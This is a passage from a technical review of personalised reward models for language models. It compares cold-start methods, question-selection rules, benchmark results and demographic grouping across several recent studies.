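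| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.6 | 95.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 |

PReF scored 94.4% on seen PersonalLLM users but 81.1% on unseen ones, the largest drop of any method. LoRe again did no better than the pooled model on PRISM, and this time it did worse than the pooled model on PersonalLLM.

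Variational Reward Factorization ranked first in every test, but its lead over the pooled model for unseen users shrank from 4.6 points with simulated people to 2.0 on Reddit and 1.4 on PRISM. The PRISM gain also depends on the training loss. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead of the cautious one, accuracy on unseen users fell to 58.1%, below the pooled model's.

The method seems most useful when a user has given very little feedback. With one comparison from each unseen PRISM user, it beat PAL, the next best method, by 1.9 points. In the same setting, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. The version of the Reddit test in the table showed no such improvement. Computing a new user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for the methods that fit them by gradient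 descent.

### Borrowing from neighbours on a graph

Like the correlation method for film ratings, CoPL describes a new user through similar earlier users. Choi and colleagues build a graph with a node for every user and every answer. One kind of link joins users to the answers they chose, and another to the answers they rejected. Every node has a vector, and a neural network repeatedly recomputes each user's vector from those of the answers they judged, and each answer's vector from those of the users who judged it. Two people who never judged the same answer can still influence each other's vectors through a third person who judged an answer in common with each of them.

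The score $s$ is the product of a user's vector and an answer's vector, and training fits these scores to all users' comparisons. A language model then learns to score new text, and the user's vector controls which of eight small add-on modules the model uses.

For an unseen user, CoPL finds the earlier users who chose at least one of the same answers and averages their vectors:

$$e_{\text{new}}=\sum_u w_u e_u,\qquad w_u\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{(a,b)}\log\sigma(s_{u,a}-s_{u,b})\Big)$$

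The inner sum is the log-probability of the new user's choices according to neighbour $u$'s scores. It runs over the new user's comparisons, where $a$ is the chosen answer and $b$ is the rejected one. The parameter $\kappa$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best-matching neighbours. Suppose one neighbour's scores give the new user's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so with $\kappa=1$ the weights are 0.81 and 0.19. This is the same calculation that placed a new user between prototypes A and B, with each neighbour acting as a prototype.

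The experiments simulated 10,000 users in two or four groups with different priorities. The 100 unseen users each supplied eight comparisons when there were two groups and 16 when there were four. The table gives the percentage accuracy for these unseen users with a two-billion-parameter language model. The last row gives the accuracy with a separate reward model for each true group and every user assigned to the correct group.

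| Model | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 60.8 | 54.0 |
| PAL | 59.8 | 57.1 |
| CoPL | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| One model per true group | 64.7 | 61.3 |

CoPL nearly matched or slightly beat the model that was given every user's group. Its weighted average of neighbours' vectors did better than a plain average, which scored 59.9% with four groups, and better than fitting a new vector by gradient descent, which scored 59.2%. But the simulated users came in a few types, so this is evidence that CoPL can recover hidden groups from sparse data, not that neighbours describe individuals better than groups do. Users of the same type also tended to get the same add-on module within the model.

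The rule for new users also requires people to judge the same answers. In the simulation, everyone judged pairs from a fixed set of 25,993, so on average about three people judged each pair in the two-group case and about six in the four-group case. In ordinary chat, a language model writes a new answer every time, so a new user would have no neighbours. A service could avoid this by asking everyone to judge a fixed set of answers when they sign up.

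### Written summaries

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) presents PLUS, which represents what is specific to each user as a written summary. One model summarises the user's preferences, and a reward model scores answers using the summary. The reward model learns from the summaries, while the summariser learns by reinforcement, with its reward based on how well the reward model predicts the user's choices. A new user needs only a summary, which can draw on other information as well as comparisons.

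The project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, reports a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalised reward model on new users and new topics. The gain is presumably relative, not 25 percentage points. The summaries also work with models that the developer can't retrain. When GPT-4o was given the summary, its answers won 72% of comparisons with its default answers.

In principle, a summary can fit an individual more closely than any set of prototypes, because it can mention a preference that no earlier user had. But the reward model learned from earlier users' summaries, so it may not respond correctly to such a preference.

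### Checking the models and describing them

A company that sorts its users into three groups has three reward models and perhaps three language models to test before release. With individual weights or vectors, every user has a different reward model, and nobody can test them all. Bose and colleagues suggest training one language model per base function and blending them for each user, which keeps the number of trained models small. The blends would still need testing, because a blend of two acceptable models may not be acceptable.

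Convex weights at least make the rewards easier to check. If every base function scores a dangerous answer below a refusal, every convex mixture does too, so a developer can test that pair on the base functions and know the result for all users. Unrestricted weights don't guarantee this. In the example with length and formality, both base functions scored the casual answer higher, but the user with weights of −1 and 1 ranked the two answers in the opposite order. The limit that keeps a convex mixture from representing unusual people also keeps it from producing some untested rewards. VPL and CoPL don't allow such a check, because their reward models depend on the user's vector in complicated ways.

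Groups are also easier to describe, since someone can read the members' choices and see what they have in common. Unrestricted base functions may not correspond to anyone's taste, and they aren't unique. Replacing "length" and "length plus formality" with "length" and "formality" leaves the set of possible users unchanged, so no experiment on users' choices could show which pair is right.

Variational Reward Factorization keeps some of this readability because its bases lie in the same space as its users. Lee and colleagues gave a language model ten comparisons from the five users nearest each base, and it produced labels such as "conversational and natural". PLUS goes further by writing a summary of each user, which that user could read and correct. But the staff of a service with a million users could read only a small sample of these summaries, whereas they could read the descriptions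 of 50 prototypes in an afternoon.

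## Choosing which questions to put to a new user

Most of the methods so far take a new user's comparisons as given. A service that asks people a few questions when they sign up can also choose those questions, and it can learn more from five good ones than from a hundred poor ones.

### Information gain

A good question is one whose answer will remove a lot of uncertainty about the user. If $\pi_k$ is the current probability that the user belongs to prototype $k$, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

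$$H(\pi)=-\sum_k \pi_k\log_2\pi_k$$

It is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when two prototypes are equally likely. The information gain of a question $q$ is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$IG(q)=H(\pi)-\sum_c P(c\mid q)\,H(\pi^{c})$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible answers, $P(c\mid q)$ is the probability of answer $c$, averaged over the prototypes, and $\pi^c$ is the list of probabilities updated after that answer.

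Suppose prototypes A and B are equally likely, and A says yes to a question 90% of the time and B 10%. After a yes, the probability of A is 0.9, and after a no it is 0.1. Either answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. If B instead says yes 80% of the time, a yes raises the probability of A to only 0.53 and a no lowers it to 0.33. The average entropy afterwards is 0.986 bits, a gain of about 0.01 bits.

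Five questions on which the prototypes clearly disagree place fewer than 1% of users in the wrong group. Five on which they nearly agree misplace about 37%, not much better than tossing a coin, and it would take roughly 280 of them to match the accuracy of the first five. Choosing the questions can therefore greatly reduce the number needed, since a random set usually contains many on which the prototypes nearly agree.

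A question can have an unpredictable answer and still not help identify a new user's group. If users in both prototypes answer yes half the time, for example, the new user's answer doesn't show which prototype they fit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns about a selection rule that favours the questions with the most random answers.

The best question also changes as the user answers. After one yes to the first question above, a second question of the same kind gains only 0.21 bits, so a question that separates A from a third prototype may now be better. The 1998 decision tree for prenatal patients also chose questions by entropy, but each answer permanently assigned the patient to one branch, whereas updating probabilities lets later answers correct an earlier one.

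### CAPE: learning how preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPE, in which users answer direct questions about their preferences instead of being shown pairs of responses. For example, they might rate how much they want a conversational tone from 1 to 5, or say they have no preference.

CAPE first learns how preferences go together from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. One version sorts people into user types, or prototypes. Suppose there are two equally common types. In the first, 80% of people want a conversational tone and 70% want humour. In the second, the figures are 20% and 10%. If a new user asks for a conversational tone, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the predicted chance that they want humour rises from 40% to 58%, even though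 CAPE hasn't asked about humour.

The other version replaces types with a Bayesian linear regression for each preference, which predicts the user's rating from the ratings given so far. CAPE can then ask about the preference whose rating would most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions for the rest. In an example from the paper, CAPE next asks about formal definitions if a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user strongly wants one. After the last question, CAPE predicts the whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer.

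The regression version, which has only about 12,000 parameters, did better than the user types on every dataset, so all the main results are for a method without prototypes.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. Each method could ask about five of 15 preferences, and the users typically cared about only two to four. One language model simulated the users, and another scored how well the final answers suited them. In the table, 0% is the score of an answer written without information about the user, and 100% is the score of one written with the user's full profile.

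| Method | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |

CAPE's main result was 80.8% alignment with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for an eight-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Giving every user the average profile, without asking anything, scored 75.5%. The five questions therefore added about five points, and the other seven points of CAPE's lead came from knowing what people generally want.

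Reinforcement learning also needed more questions than CAPE to reach the same score: 2.5 times as many in maths, seven times as many in medicine and over 15 times as many in social and common-sense problems. The ratios are this large mostly because reinforcement learning did badly. It was rewarded only after the final answer, so it had little information about which questions had helped, and in maths it ended up asking every user the same ones. In the social and common-sense problems, its score after five questions was well below that of the average profile.

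Choosing the questions carefully made hardly any difference. With five questions picked at random, CAPE scored within 0.01 of the best selection rule in every area, on a scale from 1 to 5, and in maths random questions did slightly better than information gain (4.36 against 4.34). Across all four areas, careful selection saved about one question per user. Almost all the benefit of asking came from the learned correlations, which let any answer improve predictions for other preferences. Without these correlations, asking questions barely improved on the average profile.

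### PReF: asking where the weights are least certain

PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, gained much more from choosing its questions. It describes each user by unrestricted weights on shared base functions, so it has to estimate a list of numbers rather than choose a group. After each comparison, it refits the weights with a penalty on large values, then looks for the pair of answers whose predicted score difference is most uncertain.

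PReF finds this pair with the same formula as the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, which asks for comparisons where the pooled data are weakest. But it gives past comparisons less weight if their answers were predictable. Its information matrix is

$$M=\beta I+\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,z_sz_s^{\top}$$

where $z_s$ is the difference between the two answers' base scores in the user's comparison $s$, $p_s$ is the predicted probability of one of the two choices, and $\beta$ comes from the penalty. If two answers differ by one unit of length, comparing them adds 0.25 to the information about length when the odds are even, but only about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure of the choice.

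Unlike information gain, the rule doesn't check whether the user's answer to the next question is already predictable. In theory, PReF can also have a language model write two responses for the user to compare that differ in exactly the direction it needs to learn about.

With simulated users, 15 chosen comparisons gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that 10 to 20 answers are enough to fit a new user's weights. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), the paper on VPL, reports that choosing questions by information gain halved the number needed in experiments that did not involve language models.

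Choosing the questions helped PReF much more than CAPE, and the reason is not obvious. CAPE may have gained less because it had only 15 questions available and asked a third of them, so a random selection could not be much worse than a chosen one. With PReF, many random pairs may differ mainly in ways that the user's earlier answers have already covered. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Twenty-eight volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, tested PReF. Each first made 15 comparisons chosen by the algorithm. They then made 15 more, each between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version revised to suit their estimated weights. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

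That is a clear win over the ordinary answer, but personalisation may not explain all of it. The personalised answers were revisions selected from a large pool, and revision might improve an answer for almost anyone. A comparison with answers revised to suit a different volunteer would have shown how much the person's own weights mattered. The volunteers also never answered randomly chosen questions for comparison, so only simulations support the reduction from 40 questions to 15.

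### Eight comparisons from real people

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tested information gain on real people's choices between app screens designed by language models. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of screens. On average, two people agreed on a pair only 62% of the time, so there was plenty of disagreement to learn from.

The method treats each earlier user as a prototype. It starts by giving them all equal weight and shows the new user the comparison with the highest information gain. After the new user answers, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of earlier users who would probably have given the same answer. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in the dataset and takes the weighted average of the earlier users' judgements of those pairs.

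The researchers held out each of the 20 people in turn. Accuracy was 61.12% before the held-out person had answered anything and 62.05% after eight chosen comparisons, a small gain for two or three minutes of a user's time. With only 19 other users to match against, there may have been nobody very similar, and Peng and colleagues expect that a larger dataset would help.

They then recruited 12 new people, who answered eight comparisons and judged screens made for them. The method's screens won 60.35% of their comparisons. A language model that had read each person's description of their taste picked screens from the same candidates, and those won 50.9%. But the experiment did not test the method with equal weights, which it uses before a user answers any questions. That version was already nearly as accurate in the earlier test, so most of the advantage could have come from the 20 earlier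 users' shared taste, and little from the eight questions.

### Users whom the questions miss

Some of PReF's volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions, learned from simulated users with seven kinds of preference, may not have covered what the indifferent volunteers cared about. Choosing questions well can't fix gaps in the base functions, and it may hide them.

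Suppose prototype A prefers long answers and prototype B short ones, but both choose the formal answer 90% of the time. A question about formality has zero information gain because A and B would answer it alike, so the system asks only about length. A new user who likes long, casual answers responds as A would, and after five questions the system assigns A a probability close to 1. It then predicts a 90% chance that the user will choose the formal answer, when this user nearly always chooses the casual one. Information gain measures only how well a question separates the prototypes from each other, so a question gets no credit for being able to show that none of them fits the user. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies measured how often it happens with real users.

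In *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering*, Jin and Si (2012) used film ratings and a model that describes each person by mixture weights on five or ten classes. Each test user began with three known ratings, and the system could ask for five more. When the system chose films to reduce the entropy of the weights, its predictions were worse than when it chose films at random, and on the larger dataset they hardly improved as ratings came in. Low entropy means that one class has nearly all the weight, so this method favored films expected to place each person in a single class, even though most people were mixtures of several.

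Another rule, which chose questions to make the predicted ratings more certain, did better but still did worse than random choice. Jin and Si blame its reliance on a single estimate of the user's weights, which is unreliable after three ratings. Their own method averages over all the weights that are still plausible and doesn't push the user towards one class. It beat random choice on both datasets.

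*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that questions chosen for information gain can also bias the estimate when the model has the wrong form, and that the bias grows with the misfit. For example, suppose a user's ideal answer has 300 words, but the model can only represent a preference for longer or shorter answers. Comparing a 100-word answer with a 900-word one looks very informative because the lengths differ so much. The user picks the shorter answer every time, so the fitted model wrongly predicts that the user will prefer 100 words to 300. Comparisons between ordinary answers of 100 to 400 words would have given a more accurate picture of this user.

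Keeping some questions random is a simple precaution. In the example with A and B, three random questions that happened to involve formality would probably be enough to reveal a user who fits neither prototype. If the user chose the casual answer each time, those answers would have a probability of one in a thousand under either prototype. CAPE's results suggest that random questions may be only slightly less effective than selected ones when predictions rely mostly on learned correlations, though PReF's suggest that they can be much less effective.

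The system can also test the assigned prototype on the user's next choices. These should be random questions or choices from ordinary use, because the prototype was selected to fit the earlier answers. Suppose prototype A should predict 90% of its members' choices correctly, and the system flags a user after enough wrong predictions that only about 1% of true members would be flagged. The table shows how often it would flag a user whose choices A predicts correctly only 60% of the time.

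| New choices | Wrong predictions needed for an alarm | True members wrongly flagged | Misfits caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 30 | 8 | 0.8% | 96% |

A check based on five extra choices would miss two-thirds of these users, so it has to continue after sign-up. A flagged user could go back to the pooled model until there is enough data for an individual model.

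A third option is to add "none of these" to the list of prototypes, as an imaginary user who answers every question at random. If it starts with a probability of 10%, and A and B with 45% each, asking about formality provides 0.06 bits of information instead of zero. Asking about length provides 0.48 bits, so that question still comes first. But once the answers have ruled out B, leaving A at 90% and "none of these" at 10%, the two questions are equally informative, and the system has a reason to ask about formality. Sloman and colleagues found that a similar precaution, assuming that answers are noisier, reduced the bias from chosen questions. No study described here has tested any of these three options on people whose preferences match no prototype.

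## Comparisons of the methods on the same annotators

The teams that invented the methods reported most of the gains described so far, and many of those gains come from simulated users. Two studies from 2025 compared several existing methods on the same data. With real people, the personalised methods rarely beat a pooled model by much, and some did far worse.

### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from real conversations on Chatbot Arena and in PRISM. PRISM's participants rated several answers at once on a scale from 1 to 100, so the researchers turned each set of ratings into pairs and dropped those with nearly equal scores.

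They then applied three filters to both collections. The first kept only users with at least five comparisons. In the second, GPT-4o-mini removed requests on which reasonable people wouldn't disagree, such as to sort a list of numbers. The third dropped pairs on which five language models, acting as judges, all agreed.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena, pairs | Chatbot Arena, users | PRISM, pairs | PRISM, users |
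|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original data | 33,000 | 13,383 | 68,371 | 1,396 |
| At least five comparisons | 10,092 | 1,004 | 52,580 | 1,294 |
| Open to reasonable disagreement | 3,927 | 353 | 26,663 | 734 |
| Judges not unanimous | 1,338 | 131 | 16,705 | 720 |

The filters kept half of PRISM's users but only 1% of Chatbot Arena's, so the Chatbot Arena results come from unusually frequent visitors. Even so, the median user kept had made only seven comparisons on Chatbot Arena, compared with 22 in PRISM. The first 70% of each user's comparisons were available for learning and the last 30% were used for testing. For the median Chatbot Arena user, that leaves about five comparisons to learn from and two to predict.

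SynthesizeMe, the paper's own method, turns those few comparisons into a written persona. A language model predicts which of two answers the user chose and explains why. If the prediction is right, the method keeps the explanation. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and selects the explanations that best predict a few choices set aside for validation. The model then writes a persona from the selected explanations. Finally, the method runs ten trials to select past comparisons to include with the persona when the model predicts a new choice.

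The validation step is weak for users with little data. Someone with seven comparisons has only one or two for validation. If there is one, and ten sets of explanations predict it no better than independent coin tosses, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one set will pass.

*P-GenRM* reran the main methods in 2026. The table gives their accuracy in per cent using an eight-billion-parameter language model, with standard errors over five runs. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network on many users' comparisons to predict a new user's next choice from their labelled examples, without further training.

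| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language-model judge, no user information | 56.4 ± 2.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
| Language-model judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1 ± 2.0 | 54.7 ± 0.9 |
| PAL | 57.3 ± 2.5 | 56.7 ± 1.2 |
| GPO | 57.9 ± 2.2 | 57.3 ± 1.1 |
| VPL | 58.1 ± 2.6 | 58.3 ± 0.7 |
| Pooled model | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 0.6 |
| Pooled model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 62.8 ± 0.9 |

The pooled model beat PAL by 9.9 points on Chatbot Arena and by 6.5 on PRISM, although PAL had scored 91.6% on unseen users with two opposite preferences about length. Ryan and colleagues had also found the pooled model ahead a year earlier, with 68.3% and 64.3% against 56.7% and 54.2% for PAL. Adding personas and examples to the pooled model helped on Chatbot Arena and hurt slightly on PRISM, but both changes were within the margin of error. In the rerun, only P-GenRM clearly beat the pooled model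 on both datasets.

### Why the pooled model won

The methods were not trained on the same amount of data. The pooled model needs no history for each user, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data, with 23,025 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. PAL, VPL and GPO do need a history, which limited them to the filtered benchmark. Even counting its test comparisons, this benchmark is 17 times smaller for Chatbot Arena and 2.6 times smaller for PRISM. The pooled model's training data also included the test users' own earlier comparisons, without user labels, so its scores don't quite measure how well it predicts the preferences of entirely new users.

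The methods also differed in how much of the language model they could change. The pooled model adjusted the language model through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. PAL kept the language model frozen and trained only a small network on top, with two prototypes. In its original tests, PAL had scored 13 to 17 points lower on the relabelled Reddit summaries under this kind of restriction.

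But freezing can't be the whole explanation, because VPL also used adapters and still scored only 58% on both datasets. If VPL largely ignored its user vector, as it seemed to in the tests by Choi and colleagues, it was in effect a pooled model with much less training data. Its low score would then suggest that the amount of data mattered most. Nobody has reported training a pooled model on only the filtered comparisons, which would be the obvious way to check this.

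PAL and VPL both scored within three points of the pooled model in the PRISM tests by Cai and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, which used more equal data. This is further evidence that most of their large deficit on PersonalRewardBench probably comes from the training data, but neither method clearly beat the pooled model even in these fairer tests.

Results labeled "PAL" in different tables can also come from different methods. The formula that Ryan and colleagues give for PAL combines the fixed ideal points of PAL-A with the product score of PAL-B, so it doesn't exactly match either version. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, changed PAL because the original code stores weights only for users seen in training.

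Another reason for the weak results is that each user supplied little data. Five noisy choices can leave even a single PAL weight very uncertain, as calculated earlier. Each PRISM user supplied more comparisons, but from only about five conversations. SynthesizeMe didn't improve steadily as PRISM users gave more comparisons, and Ryan and colleagues suspect that the extra comparisons mostly came from longer conversations on the same topic.

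It is harder to tell how much these users disagree. Each person judged answers to their own prompts, so the benchmark can't show whether two people would choose differently between the same answers. The third filter selects for disagreement among language models, which isn't the same as disagreement among users. Five models may split on a pair because the answers are almost equally good, in which case the user's choice may be close to random and personalisation won't predict it.

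The pooled model beat a language-model judge with no user information by 11 points on both datasets by learning what users of these platforms tend to choose, so there were clearly many shared preferences that the judge had missed. The personas were also fairly generic. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched what the PRISM participant had said they wanted from a language model. With personas from a 70-billion-parameter model, it found a match for 56% of participants when the persona was their own and for 46 to 47% when it was somebody else's.

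### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement directly, using datasets in which several users judged the same pairs. They called a pair controversial if any user differed from the others, and highly controversial if at least 30% of users differed from the majority. They also recorded how often each user agreed with the majority vote, and called those who agreed less than half the time minority users.

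| Dataset | Users | Controversial pairs | Highly controversial pairs | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 workers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

P-SOUPS gives its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree about almost everything. The Reddit workers, the only real people in the study, disagreed much less, and some of their disagreement may be carelessness. If five people had identical tastes but each picked the wrong answer one time in eight, they would disagree on 49% of pairs. But at least two of them would differ from the majority on only 12% of pairs, compared with 27% in the table. Something else must explain the difference, such as real differences in taste or some pairs being much harder than others.

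All eight methods used language models with about seven billion parameters. None is a pure prototype method, but one is the reward-model version of P-RLHF, which learns each user's vector jointly with those of the other users. The table gives percentage accuracy on seen users, using the largest training set for each dataset.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing general reward model | 51 | 62 | 65 |
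| Retrieval of the user's similar past choices | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| Pooled model | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Pooled model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| GPO | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| VPL | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| Individual models | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| P-RLHF | 86 | 88 | 68 |

Individual models outscored every other method except P-RLHF on the two synthetic datasets. They had a lot of data, up to 100,000 comparisons from one user on PersonalLLM. P-RLHF beat them by 2 points on PersonalLLM and by 6 on the other two datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute this gain of up to 6% to learning from other users as well.

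That gain depended on having enough data. With only 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, individual models scored 74% and P-RLHF 55%. Sharing data across users did worse here, although one would expect it to help most when data are scarce. P-RLHF also had to learn which users differed and how, and in this dataset the other users' labels mostly contradicted each other.

The headline 36% gap between methods also comes from simulated users with strongly conflicting preferences. On P-SOUPS, P-RLHF scored 86%, while the model with the user's ID in the prompt scored 50%, no better than guessing. On the workers' real choices, individual models did slightly worse than the pooled model. An existing reward model with no training on those choices scored 65%, higher than every method except P-RLHF.

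### New users and synthetic labels

Dong and colleagues' tests on new users, with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons each, used only PersonalLLM.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 | 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Model of the most similar earlier user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

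With 100 comparisons, GPO scored 85%, the same as an individual model with a full dataset. Using the model of the most similar earlier user barely helped, even with 300 comparisons. Prototype bias explains this better than choosing the wrong match, which is unlikely to be the main problem after so many comparisons. There were only a few earlier users, and perhaps none of them closely resembled the new one.

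GPO's success with simulated users didn't carry over to real people. On PersonalRewardBench it scored about nine points below the pooled model on Chatbot Arena and six below on PRISM. The two results don't contradict each other, because the real users gave fewer comparisons and the pooled model had more training data. But 83% after 30 comparisons from a simulated user is poor evidence of how well preferences can be predicted from five choices by a real person.

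A simulated user is easier to predict for two reasons. The first is consistency. Dong and colleagues point out that synthetic users never change their minds, while they expect that real people would give the same answer at most about 90% of the time. They describe the room for personalisation as the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the user's consistency. As a rough illustration, if someone picks the answer they truly prefer 90% of the time, no model can predict more than 90% of their choices, and a pooled model at 67% leaves at most 23 points to gain. (Asked the same question twice, this person would give matching answers only 82% of the time, so a repeat test would slightly understate the limit.)

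The second reason is that the designer decides how much users differ, so this can vary even between tests with the same name. In Lee and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, the pooled model scored 90.5% on unseen users, which left very little for personalisation to add. In the version that Dong and colleagues used, it scored 74%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results on PersonalLLM and two other widely used tests, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, all of which have constructed or simulated users. In that paper, VPL scored 50.1% on PersonalLLM with a language model of half a billion parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported 86.9% for VPL with a model of about the same size. Their VPL could have reached that score by learning only the tastes that users share.

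### Losses on safety and reasoning

Training on users' preferences can also make a reward model worse at recognising safe answers and correct reasoning. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that was already good at both and tested it again after training. They found a loss of up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax".

| Accuracy after training on | Model | Safety | Reasoning |
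|---|---|---:|---:|
| (before training) | Existing reward model | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 70% | 58% |
| | Individual | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 83% | 75% |
| | Individual | 88% | 83% |
| Reddit | Pooled | 87% | 83% |
| | Individual | 93% | 84% |

The name is misleading, because the pooled models lost more than the individual ones in every case. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model lost 22 points on safety and the individual models lost 10. For the Reddit workers, the individual models lost nothing on either measure. The losses seem to come from further training on narrow or contradictory labels, whether or not the model is personal. Grouping users with similar preferences might reduce the contradictions, but the study didn't test group models.

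### Minority users

A method can have high average accuracy and still predict some people's preferences badly. In PersonalLLM, user 8 agreed least with the others, matching the majority vote only 33% of the time. The next table compares this user with the other seven.

| Method | Average of users 1–7 | Lowest of users 1–7 | User 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled model | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| VPL | 77% | 58% | 35% |
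| GPO | 71% | 46% | 81% |
| P-RLHF | 88% | 83% | 57% |
| Individual models | 82% | 73% | 71% |

The pooled model predicted user 8's choices about as badly as following the majority would. If all its predictions were reversed, they would have been right 65% of the time, compared with 57% for P-RLHF. P-RLHF had the best average, but learning from the other users apparently pulled its predictions for user 8 towards their tastes. The individual model was 14 points better than P-RLHF for this user.

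GPO was best for user 8 but worse than guessing for two others, so it didn't protect unusual users in general. VPL's scores match the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users. Either VPL's predictions again didn't depend on its user vector, or someone copied a row by mistake.

User 8 is a reward model, not a person, and none of the Reddit workers was close to being a minority user by this definition. There is less evidence from real people. When *P-GenRM* counted each of its PRISM clusters equally, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter pooled model fell from 63.4% to 60.6%. This suggests that the pooled model, unlike P-GenRM, did worse on the smaller clusters. But the clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions, so they may suit it better than other methods.

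Grouping users doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In PREC's tests on simulated robots, grouping had no clear advantage for the worst-off users when labels were scarce. A user like number 8 needs a prototype that reflects their own preferences, but in a large population, using one of a few prototypes for a single person does little to reduce the average error that the method minimises.

### Demographic groups

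A service could group new users by age, sex, race or education instead of asking them for comparisons. This would work only if people in the same demographic group had similar preferences.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text together with the person's demographic details, an ID number or both. For people in the training data, demographic details improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographic details to the ID number made no difference.

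For people who weren't in the training data, demographic details gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Comparing people whose combination of details was unique with people who shared a common profile explained why. Nearly all the benefit had gone to those with unique profiles. If only one participant is a Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, so the model can learn her personal habits from it. It learns very little that applies to others who fit the same description.

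These were ratings of texts by people in the United States, not choices between chatbot answers. The evidence is also not unanimous. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details helped and ID numbers didn't. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) argues for using demographic patterns on the grounds that models of individual annotators handle differences between groups poorly. But it contrasts its rating tasks with recommender systems, where preferences are more individual and demographic patterns are weak. Choosing between two chatbot answers is arguably more like choosing a film than rating how offensive a comment is.

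The direct evidence on choices comes from PRISM, and the effects are small. Ryan and colleagues gave a language-model judge each person's demographic details. With a three-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0%, higher than every version of SynthesizeMe with that model. With a 70-billion-parameter model, demographic details lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 53.9%, while examples of the person's past choices raised it to 57.8%. *P-GenRM* tested OpenAI's o3 on 15% of PRISM. The model scored 62.4% without information about the user, 63.3% with demographic details and 64.2% with the user's own written instructions about how a model should answer.

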